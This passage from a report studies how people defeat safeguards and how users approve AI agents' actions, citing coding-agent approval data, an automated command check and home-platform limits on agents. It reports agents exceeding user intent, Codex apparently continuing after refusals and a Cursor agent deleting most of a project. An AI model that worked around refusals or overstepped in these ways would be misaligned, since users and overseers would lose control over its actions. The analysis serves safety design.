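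IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* credits both better design and growing awareness of the benefits. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* quotes IIHS as saying the new designs are "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Because carmakers made the systems harder to turn off and less annoying at the same time, the count cannot show which change mattered more. Some drivers may be content with the new warning. Others may dislike it as much as ever but not know where the menu is, like the participants in van Harten's study who could not find a setting, except that here the confusion keeps a safeguard on.

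The speed warnings show how much the form of a warning can matter, though the difference between 70% and 14% may also reflect which carmakers used sound and how they set it at the factory. A high figure does not prove that drivers pay attention. They may leave a small dashboard symbol on because it is easy to ignore, and habituation makes it easier still. A platform that judged door alerts only by how many residents kept them on might choose one that residents rarely notice.

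### Machine guards in German factories

Factory workers defeat safeguards meant to keep them from losing fingers. In 2006, the German accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now DGUV, published two surveys about metalworking machines. A common safeguard on these machines is a switch that stops the moving parts when someone opens the door. People defeat the switch by removing it, wiring around it, or inserting a spare key so that the machine behaves as if the door were closed.

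*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a survey of 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or company safety experts. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices are defeated, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Safety experts employed by the companies gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

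Nobody inspected a representative sample of machines to obtain the 37% figure, but later writers often treat it as a measurement. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), for example, presents it as the share of devices that people had bypassed.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a lower figure, 27.2% of machines, from a follow-up survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. This does not show a decline, because the new survey asked about machines, each of which may have several protective devices, and covered more industries. In wood and metal companies alone, the estimate was 39.6% of machines. Still, 57.3% of respondents believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years.

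The second survey in 2006 is more informative about causes because it shows what people were trying to do. Inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire when they came across a defeated safeguard or an employee pointed one out, and collected 202 cases. This method misses well-hidden changes, such as those in software.

About a quarter of the operators said defeating the safeguard made the work faster. Others wanted to see what the tool was doing, and just over 9% could not do the job otherwise. Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average. In ten cases, the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or a code. Fifty-eight percent of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so they were not especially old.

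In 69% of the cases where operators defeated a safeguard for a particular task, they did not restore it for normal automatic operation. Most could have restored it quickly, but the defeated safeguard no longer caused the inconvenience that might have reminded them to.

Operators also rated the hazard lower than inspectors did, at 2.53 on average against 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). DGUV assumes that the inspectors were closer to the truth, and suggests that operators who work beside an open guard for months without an accident come to regard it as safe. The inspectors may also have exaggerated, since looking for hazards is their job. But 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had happened on the 202 machines, although the defeated safeguard was not necessarily the only cause.

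People defeat some safeguards less often than others. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as doors, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. A light barrier does not block the view or need opening and closing. According to 63.3% of respondents, people most often defeat safeguards while finding and clearing faults, a task for which they need to see the machine move.

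A British study of computer-controlled machine tools, *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, reached a similar conclusion. It found that operators often considered the guards impractical and that poor machine design was a major reason for defeating them.

Managers have an influence too. Where they tolerated the defeat of safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a defeated safeguard, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. But the same people answered both questions, and anyone who has seen many defeated safeguards is more likely to know of a manager who allowed it. Residents have no manager to answer to, though an accident can raise the question of liability.

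### Assessing the incentive to defeat

Designers can make a guard's switch harder to reach, but people will still have the same reason to defeat the guard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the ISO 14119 standard for interlocks on machine guards, has designers address that reason as well. ISO's final draft defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses the interlock. The objects it lists include coins, adhesive tape and string.

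An annex to the standard contains a method for assessing the incentive, which DGUV's research institute developed. DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web application that carries out the assessment, and DGUV's *A new app* (2018) explain how it works:

1. The designer lists the machine's protective devices and its operating modes, such as automatic running, setup and service.
2. For each device, the designer lists every task that someone has to do in the area it protects.
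3. For each task, the designer asks whether the operating mode permits it and whether someone can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the machine is not safe, whatever the other answers are.
4. The designer then rates what someone would gain by defeating the device, such as faster work or a better view. The ratings are none, minor and substantial, according to Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, a poster from a maker of safety equipment.
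5. If there is any gain, even a minor one, there is an incentive, and the designer changes the machine or adds an operating mode to reduce it.

A machine might, for instance, have a setup mode in which it moves slowly while the door is open. Designers can also make the safeguard physically harder to bypass, such as by hiding the switch or fastening it permanently.

The method depends on how well the designer knows the work, since someone who has never had to clear a jam may not list it. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* describes a longer version for companies that already use the machines, based partly on an earlier review that found 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards. Five safety practitioners tried it on 18 machines in Quebec and gave it a satisfaction score of 82%. But people had already bypassed the safeguards on these machines, so the trial could not show whether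 the tool gives low scores where nobody is tempted to do so. The trial also did not test whether using the tool reduces bypassing.

### Ovens, heaters and the same test at home

Many ovens turn themselves off after a fixed time, often twelve hours, in case someone forgets them. On some models, the owner can disable this in the settings, for example to slow-cook food for longer than the limit. Many observant Jews do not switch appliances on or off on the Sabbath, so some ovens also have a Sabbath mode that keeps the oven on past the usual limit to keep food warm.

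Cooktops and portable heaters often have automatic shutoffs, but the owner cannot always change them. Many induction cooktops run longer at low heat than at high heat before shutting off, which lets a pot of stock simmer and still limits the damage from a forgotten frying pan.

The counts for alarms, cars and machines don't include oven shutoff timers, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how many people change one. The shutoff rarely interrupts anyone, so most owners have little reason to change it. A useful count would separate owners who disabled the shutoff permanently from those who suspended it for a day with Sabbath mode, because only the first group lacks the protection in everyday use.

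The method from ISO 14119 was not written for homes, but its questions work there. The answers below are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Task | Possible without defeating it? | Gain from defeating it | Change that would reduce the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm near the kitchen | Frying dinner | Yes, with interruptions | Substantial | A photoelectric alarm, or a mute that ends by itself |
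| Spoken PIN on the front door | Coming home with full hands | Yes | Minor | A hands-free method that nobody can overhear |
| Oven shutoff after twelve hours | A fourteen-hour roast | No | Substantial | A longer limit for this roast only |
| Heater shutoff after eight hours | Keeping pipes from freezing in an empty house | No | Substantial | A low-temperature mode without the time limit |

The oven and the heater fail at the third step because the resident cannot do the task with the safeguard as it is. If the oven's automatic shutoff can only be on or off, she will disable it for one roast and, judging by the German operators, may well leave it disabled.

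Reducing the incentive to disable a safeguard becomes more important when an agent operates the devices, because disabling it takes less effort. A machine operator needed about 12 minutes to defeat a guard, and a driver may have to search through a menu to turn off a lane warning. A resident with an agent could say "stop the oven turning itself off". The agent should treat this as a request about the current meal and extend the limit once, leaving the shutoff in place for the next time someone forgets the oven.

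## How people approve the actions of software agents

Coding agents ask programmers for approval many times a day, before changing files or running commands. Nearly all the evidence on how people respond to agents' prompts therefore comes from programmers, and much of it comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that, under its original default settings, Claude Code asked users to approve every file it wrote and every shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

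Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan, which describes a whole piece of work, than to reject a request to list the files in a folder. Someone who rejects a plan may just want a better one.

An approval rate of 97% would be appropriate if nearly all the commands were harmless, but it is a poor measure of how users respond to the dangerous ones. Suppose ten in every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. If users went from refusing all ten to approving all ten, the approval rate would rise from 97.0% to 97.1%.

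Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate as 93%. If that rate is comparable to the later one, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have started proposing fewer bad commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts bother them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% had a rule for all shell commands and another 43% had one for a whole interpreter, such as Python. If both are shares of all users, as the total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

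Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts a single click on "don't ask again" the same as months of work without any prompts. A more useful figure is that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts. Some of those sessions may run in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is reasonable.

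### The planted commands

Measuring how many dangerous commands people catch requires knowing which commands are dangerous. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic knew this because it had planted the dangerous commands itself. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Anthropic also ran the planted commands past its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews commands before they run. The testers caught 13.6% and the check blocked 89%. The company's counts also show how often the two agreed:

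| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, the testers would have stopped only six commands that the check let through. Their approval would have added little because the check already caught most of the commands they rejected.

The testers may have been less careful because they had nothing of their own at risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of programmers said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects.

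About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

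Early in the session, before they had much time to tire of prompts, about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Repetition within the session therefore can't be the main reason they missed so many dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to the test environment.

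Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

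This comparison involves real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged more trivial problems in sessions with the automated check, the share of flagged problems that involved serious harm would be lower there even if the check had prevented no harm.

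Anthropic has an interest in justifying its new default, but a somewhat more careful group of testers would not have closed the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The comparison is with people who were barely reading, though, so it is weak evidence of how the check compares with someone who reads every command.

### What the check blocked by mistake

A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in the tester experiment, so judging the 89% also requires knowing how many harmless commands this check blocks. Anthropic's August post doesn't include that number. It does report that about 10% of sessions included at least one block at Gusto, a customer whose engineers had been bypassing permission checks out of fatigue. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure would be the same if most of those blocks had been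 mistakes.

According to the earlier post, Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 actions from its own employees' use of Claude Code, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Other companies' engineers may work in ways that the check handles less well. At the same rate, in a home where an agent takes forty harmless actions a day, the check would wrongly block one about every six days.

Anthropic also tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, may not intend to let Claude overwrite the project's history. At home,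 "let the guests in" could likewise be mistaken for permission to admit whoever is at the door.

Anthropic concedes in the earlier post that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". In the August post, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. On Anthropic's own evidence, then, the check is a good replacement for careless approval but may be worse than careful review.

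A wrong refusal usually does a programmer little harm, because Claude looks for another way to do the job and often finds one, but a resident locked out of her house may have no other way in. An agent that found another way in, such as opening the garage, could also defeat the purpose of a correct refusal.

### Code reviewers over seven months

Anthropic's experiment covers single sessions, so it can't show what happens as people get used to an agent over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' code for public software projects over seven months in 2025. Agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a reviewer can approve, send back or just comment on. Each of the 400 reviewers in the study had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

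The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Individual approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. The researchers also sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. From the least experienced group to the most experienced, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

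Yu and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Justified trust.** Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was usually sound, and sensibly became readier to approve it.
- **Workload.** Reviewers had too many pull requests to deal with, and eventually let them through. The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing queue.
- **Habituation.** After many good experiences, reviewers inspected the code less.

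They favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. In their view, reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

This argument is weak because people who have good reason to trust someone's work usually do check it less. The number of comments is also a poor measure of attention, since reviewers often comment because they have found something to fix. If the agents' code had improved, approvals would have risen and comments fallen even if every reviewer had read as carefully as before.

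The researchers tried to rule out other causes. The pull requests did not get smaller over time, although they may have become better written. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as time passes.

The best of these tests compared agents' code with code people wrote for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient toward all code. But the rise for agents' code could reflect better agents rather than more lenient reviewers, because the makers of all four agents in the study updated them during the year.

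The researchers could not prove habituation because they had no measure of the code's quality, such as the number of bugs people later found in the approved changes. They acknowledge that the rise in approvals could be rational if the agents improved.

Even the most experienced group of reviewers approved only 42.4% of the time, while programmers approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Repeated exposure to an agent's work evidently doesn't turn every review into a formality. Reviewers comment on finished work under their own names and can take hours to do it, while a programmer facing a permission prompt has to answer before the agent can continue. A home platform might therefore get more considered answers by asking residents to review the agent's actions once a week than by asking about each one, as long as none of those actions needed approval beforehand.

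### Why programmers stop reading

When Salerno and colleagues surveyed programmers about how they handle permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Some look mainly at one detail, such as the file name. People tend to overstate how careful they are, and the participants were volunteers, so the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

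One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but then noticed that the agent was "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". This sounds more like a conclusion from experience than habituation, although the interviewee may have been explaining a habit afterwards. Another, with three hours left to deliver work, would read nothing, test the result and ship it. A third still read every request and found it exhausting.

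Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some permission systems learn from a user's past decisions to answer for her later. If she approved forty unlock requests without paying attention while hurrying to make dinner, such a system could start approving every unlock request from the agent, giving it a standing permission that she never granted.

A refusal can also block less than the user expects. The interviewee who found the requests exhausting had refused several from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the user could not tell. A resident who refuses to unlock the front door for a stranger probably wants to keep the stranger out entirely, so the refusal should also cover the garage.

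Careless or uninformed approval can lead to lost or damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of such incidents, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and taken mostly from pages where users report software bugs. User approval played a part in 105 of them, including 80 with automatic approval and 31 with uninformative prompts.

In one example of an uninformative prompt, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a long line of code containing several commands and offered an option not to ask again about one of them. That command can also edit other files, so a user who picked that option just to get past the unreadable prompt would have approved far more than one replacement.

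In another report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its file-deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The same study describes a similar problem with sandboxes. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, the software offers to run the command outside it, and users who see this offer repeatedly may turn the sandbox off.

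These reports cannot show how often approval goes wrong, because people are more likely to post about losing a folder than about a prompt that prevented the loss. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. The others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses with no known victim. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label the full set, then reviewed its work.

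The reports also don't show that prompts would have prevented the damage in the 80 cases of automatic approval. If those users had read no more carefully than Anthropic's testers, most would have approved the harmful command anyway. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 of the reports, and failures in the software that runs its commands contributed to 218, so the user's approval was often only one of several things that went wrong.

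### Agents that handle email, money and documents

Coding prompts are hard to read, which could explain much of this carelessness. Two experiments tested people on everyday tasks instead. In Yan's simulated day, the 34 people who had to decide on each action approved 40% of those that went beyond the user's request. Participants who had written their own rules approved 67% of such actions when their "ask" rules sent them back for a decision.

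Yan's design cannot isolate the cause of the gap between 40% and 67%, partly because the second group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. All the groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how many of the agent's improper actions went unstopped.

Participants distinguished between actions. In the group that approved each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. This group refused about 60% of the excessive actions overall, compared with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Plain descriptions of each action probably helped. Participants also made only 18 decisions, seven of them about excessive actions, so they were often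 reminded that the agent could overstep, whereas at home months could pass between bad requests.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better prompt helps people notice danger that comes from an agent's earlier steps. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

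The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and divided them among four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions about email, documents or purchasing, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
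| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing the same facts better may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate it as a reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They treat their results as exploratory because they had not registered their analysis in advance.

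The same problem could arise at home if an agent copies the alarm code into a note about the boiler, then asks to share the note with a plumber. "Share boiler note with plumber?" sounds harmless. The resident can make a good decision only if the prompt shows that the note contains the code.

The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, forty prompts a day would take a resident 22 minutes. She would probably stop reading them well before the first week ended. An experiment with 12 decisions is too short to show how quickly the benefit would disappear. The fullest prompt therefore makes sense only for the few actions whose danger depends on what came before.

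### From code to the front door

No experiment seems to have measured how often people refuse harmful requests from an agent that controls home devices. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) had 15 people try a language-model controller for devices such as lights, blinds and a door lock. It tested how easy the controller was to use and whether it could adapt to people's preferences when the devices changed, but not how people approve its actions. Yan's four categories of rule covered spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, but not physical control.

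Applying the results to homes is therefore an inference. Residents might do better than programmers, because almost anyone understands "Unlock the front door?", while a line of code can be hard to follow even for a professional. The resident also has her own family and belongings to protect.

Other differences make prompts harder to judge at home. Anthropic's testers were at a computer, working on the task the prompts were about, and they knew they were being evaluated. The resident may be driving or bathing a child when her phone buzzes. Anyone who read the testers' command could also see that it was dangerous, whereas a fake courier's request can look genuine.

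The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for homes. It is more plausible that residents, like programmers, will approve nearly everything when nearly everything is harmless, and that many will look for a way to stop the prompts. People showed both tendencies with browser warnings and hospital alerts, where they had no AI agent to supervise.

A home platform could measure its own catch rate by adapting Anthropic's method. With residents' consent to occasional tests, it could replace the text of one prompt with a harmful request, such as "Turn off the smoke alarm in the hall?", and record the answer without sending any command to the alarm. It would have to tell residents about the test straight afterwards, so that anyone who had approved the request knew the alarm was still on. Repeating the test at random times about a month and a year later would show whether residents had become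 less careful. The platform would also need to count how often they refused ordinary requests, because someone who refuses everything would also pass the test.

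## What home platforms ask, refuse or leave to the user

A resident can approve an agent's request to unlock the door only if her home platform allows the request. Some platforms refuse such commands, and others carry them out without asking for confirmation. The platform also determines whether users can change its rule, which matters a great deal if people tend to relax rules that annoy them.

### Google Home and outside agents

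On 16 September 2026, Google opened early access to Home MCP, which lets outside agents such as Claude and OpenClaw read and control the devices in a Google Home. MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Constantin reports that a connected agent can reach every device and its history. For example, a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the camera clips, but the agent can't unlock the door for them.

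Users must authorize an agent before it can connect, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*. This is a kind of standing permission, because it covers commands the user has not yet seen. Google's own protections include a limit on the rate of requests and a ban on sensitive actions, according to Xataka's *Google ya permite a cualquier agente de IA que controle tu casa*. A rate limit may stop an agent that sends commands in a loop, but it would not prevent a single harmful command, such as turning off the heating on a freezing night.

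Neither protection involves a prompt to the resident. If she sees one before the heating changes, it probably comes from the agent's own software, as it does in Claude Code. Two households with the same thermostat could therefore see very different numbers of prompts. Google warns in its developer documentation, which Constantin quotes, that connecting some agents can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

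For now, few people can connect an agent this way. Early access is limited to American subscribers on a $20-a-month plan, who must create a project on Google's cloud service, set up a sign-in screen and obtain credentials. Google suggests asking the agent to do this setup. The agent would then be preparing its own access to the user's home, so the user should check what they are authorizing at the end. Most early users will probably be technically minded, so their experience may not show how an ordinary household would manage.

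### Garage doors, alarms and routines

Press accounts agree that agents can't unlock doors, but only Tom's Guide reports that Google also stops them from opening garage doors and disarming security alarms. Constantin, Shivam and Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* mention only unlocking, possibly because it is the clearest example of a sensitive action.

An older Google help page gives some support to the claim about garage doors. According to the page, the Gemini phone app, which runs Google's own AI, can't perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. Google may well apply similar limits to outside agents. The page doesn't mention alarms, so Tom's Guide is the only source for the claim about them. A resident whose garage leads into the house should test whether her agent can open the garage door before she relies on the ban.

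In November 2026, Google also let agents view, create and update automations, rules that run by themselves, such as one that closes the blinds at sunset. Sensitive actions remain blocked, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026). As TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) explains, agents can also change routines that residents made in the Google Home app. The agents can switch a routine off but can't permanently delete it.

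This last limit does more to preserve the routines a resident has set up than to keep her home safe. Suppose she has a routine that turns off the heater when everyone leaves, and an agent disables it to keep the dog warm for an afternoon. The routine still exists, but the heater will also stay on when everyone leaves the next day unless someone remembers to turn the routine back on.

Google's help page describes routines as a convenience and tells users not to create any that could cause injury or harm if they fail to start or stop. This is sound advice, since a routine may depend on the internet connection. But someone who has just been offered an easy way to turn off a heater may not look for a warning on a help page.

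### What Gemini asks

In 2025, researchers showed that Gemini could be tricked into operating devices in a home. A rule that covers only outside agents would therefore leave part of the risk in place.

It is unclear whether Google added confirmation prompts in response. The help page for the Gemini phone app describes actions the app can't perform, but mentions no prompts for those it can. It describes home device control as a preview feature, so the page may be out of date.

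Since the November update, Gemini for Home, the assistant in Google's speakers and displays, more often asks a question such as "Which bedroom?" instead of guessing when a command could apply to several devices. A reflexive "yes" doesn't answer this, so the resident has to take in at least part of the question. However, Gemini asks because the command is ambiguous, and a dangerous command can be clear, such as "unlock the front door" in a home with one front door.

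### One door, several routes

The rule for a front door also depends on how the command reaches it. Google treats ordinary third-party apps differently from agents. Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* explains that an app must complete a certification before it can request access to sensitive devices such as locks. A vacation rental app, unlike a film streaming app, has a good reason to request that access.

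| Who or what sends the command | What happens at the front door | Can the user change this? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside agent, through Google Home MCP | Google refuses to unlock it | No | Constantin, September 2026 |
| The Gemini phone app | Google refuses some actions on locks and doors | The help page describes no way to do so | Google, undated |
| A third-party app linked to Google Home | The app can request access to locks once it is certified | Yes, a manager of the home can revoke its access | Google, undated |
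| A person using the Google Home app with a Matter lock | The person types a passcode, or taps once if one-tap entry is on | Yes | 9to5Google, undated |
| A person carrying a digital key in Google Wallet | A compatible lock opens at a tap or as the person approaches | Yes, adding the key is optional | Google, November 2026 |
| An AI app, through Home Assistant | It depends on whether the user has given the app access to the lock | Yes | Shivam, September 2026 |

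Google introduced the digital key two months after it barred agents from unlocking doors. The two decisions are consistent because the key works only when the phone is at the door, while an agent can send an unlock command from anywhere, even in response to a text message from someone posing as a courier. The key would also let a shopper with full hands get in without saying a PIN where strangers can hear it.

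One-tap entry lets users unlock the door without typing a passcode, even remotely. A resident who turns it on because she is tired of typing her passcode on the doorstep also makes it easier to unlock the door by mistake from her office. She might choose differently if the app had separate settings for unlocking at the door and unlocking remotely.

Certification makes it harder for an unsuitable app to get access to a lock. Google requires the developer to show that the app handles data securely and follows a policy on data use. Certification doesn't show that each later unlock command is appropriate, so a certified rental app could still let in a guest who has the wrong date.

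Shivam also compares Amazon's, Apple's and Samsung's home platforms, covering how their AI reaches devices but not how it handles a request to unlock a door. Anyone choosing between Alexa+, Apple Home and SmartThings would still need to check whether the assistant can unlock the door, whether it first requires a PIN or an unlocked phone, and who in the household can remove that requirement.

### Fixed limits and adjustable ones

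Users can't lift Google's ban on unlocking doors. As Shivam describes Google's restrictions, the platform sets them, and users don't choose them for each device. In Home Assistant, users choose which devices an AI app can reach, one by one. This allows them to follow Digital Trends' recommendation to give an AI "the keys one permission at a time".

A resident cannot lift a fixed limit, even when she is tired of prompts or believes a convincing lie. She also cannot make an exception for her father, as she could with an adjustable limit.

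Users may also relax an adjustable limit without meaning to. Home Assistant groups its tools for AI apps into sets. One set controls the devices that the user has chosen to expose. Another, which only administrators can use, manages Home Assistant itself, and an app with access to it can read everything in the system and "perform any action". That wording would include unlocking a door that the user had chosen not to expose.

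People have good reasons to want the administrative tools. Xataka reports that Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge used Claude to set up Home Assistant, and that Claude easily handled troubleshooting, automations and the design of a control panel. A user who wants similar help may grant broad access, possibly to the whole house, for an afternoon's repairs and then forget to withdraw it.

A fixed limit also applies only to the platform that sets it. Matter, the industry standard for connected devices, lets a lock work with several of the major platforms. A resident annoyed by Google's ban could connect the same lock to Home Assistant and give her agent access to it there, despite the ban. Perhaps few people would go to that trouble, but those who run agents at home are more likely than most to know how.

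Google can also change its own rules at any time. Home MCP is still in early access, and within two months of opening it, Google had let agents edit automations and control more types of devices. Residents who rely on the ban on unlocking doors need to know if Google lifts it.

Google Home distinguishes administrators from members and lets users adjust what each member can control and whether that member can see the lock's history, according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update*. Children under 13 can join as members with basic controls, such as turning lights on and off. These limits may not help if a parent connects an agent that can't tell who is speaking.

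Google already notifies the rest of the household when someone opts in to its experimental AI features, according to the same help page that covers the Gemini phone app. It could also notify them when someone connects an agent or turns on one-tap entry. This would have the same benefits and dangers as a notice about a removed PIN.

### Heaters, ovens and valves

Google's page on third-party apps describes sensitive devices as those that can provide physical access to the home or share sensitive data. Locks fit the first description and cameras the second. Heaters, ovens and water valves fit neither, although a heater can start a fire and an open valve can flood a house. If Google applies the same description to agents, that would explain why accounts of Home MCP mention limits on doors but not on heat or water.

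The November update extended what agents can do with thermostats, kitchen appliances, car chargers, and smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. GoogleWatchBlog reports that agents can now check these devices' status and control them, but it does not specify which functions each device offers. This matters for an oven, because turning on the grill in an empty house is much riskier than reading how much time is left. The update does not add valves, though an agent that can reach every device in a Google Home, as Constantin describes, could presumably reach a connected valve.

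If "control" includes silencing the smoke alarms, an agent could recreate the problem with the Nest Protect, which people could silence unintentionally. Tom's Guide reports a ban on disarming security alarms, but that might not cover smoke alarms, since they don't detect intruders.

A manager of a Google Home can revoke a third-party app's access to a type of device, such as thermostats. Google's page doesn't mention Home MCP, and Shivam's description suggests that users can't do this there. Even if they could, revoking access to thermostats would also stop the agent from making small, useful daily adjustments. The resident needs a temperature limit, so that the agent can lower the heating by two degrees but not far enough for the pipes to freeze.

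Home Assistant users can choose not to expose heaters, ovens and valves to an agent, but this setting doesn't control what the agent does with the devices it can reach. A portable heater plugged into a smart plug is even harder to protect, because it may appear on the platform only as a switch. A user who exposes every plug so that the agent can turn off the lamps may also give it control of the heater.

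When the platform sets no limit, the resident depends on the appliance's own safeguards. An oven that turns itself off after twelve hours will do so whether a person or an agent turned it on, as long as the agent can't change the timer.

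## A cost model for deciding when to ask

When neither the platform nor the appliance limits what an agent may do with a lock or a heater, the agent's developer has to decide which commands need the resident's approval. One way is to compare what a prompt is likely to save with what it costs. The agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the catch rate, L is the loss that a refusal would avoid, and c is the cost of the prompt to the resident. The left side is the average loss that one prompt prevents.

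### The same prompt at two catch rates

Suppose, for illustration, that one unlock request in 1,000 is harmful, that a harmful request costs the household $2,000, and that each prompt costs the resident $0.20 in time and annoyance. If the resident caught every harmful request, each prompt would prevent an average loss of $2. The table instead uses the catch rates of Anthropic's testers.

| Catch rate | Average loss prevented | Cost of the prompt | Net value |
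|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, early in a session | $0.34 | $0.20 | $0.14 |
| 5%, after fifty or more prompts | $0.10 | $0.20 | −$0.10 |

The prompt pays early in the session and not later. It breaks even at a catch rate of 10%.

This doesn't make the later unlock request safe to run without a prompt. Each unlock request carries an average risk of $2 at any time of day, and a prompt that the resident barely reads removes only ten cents of it. If $2 is too much, the developer needs a better prompt or a different safeguard.

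The result also depends heavily on the cost of a prompt. At $14.50 an hour, twice the US federal minimum wage, $0.20 covers about 50 seconds of a user's time, but a tap on a phone takes perhaps five. The example therefore assumes that the interruption costs much more than the tap. If a prompt cost only $0.02, it would be worth showing even at a 5% catch rate.

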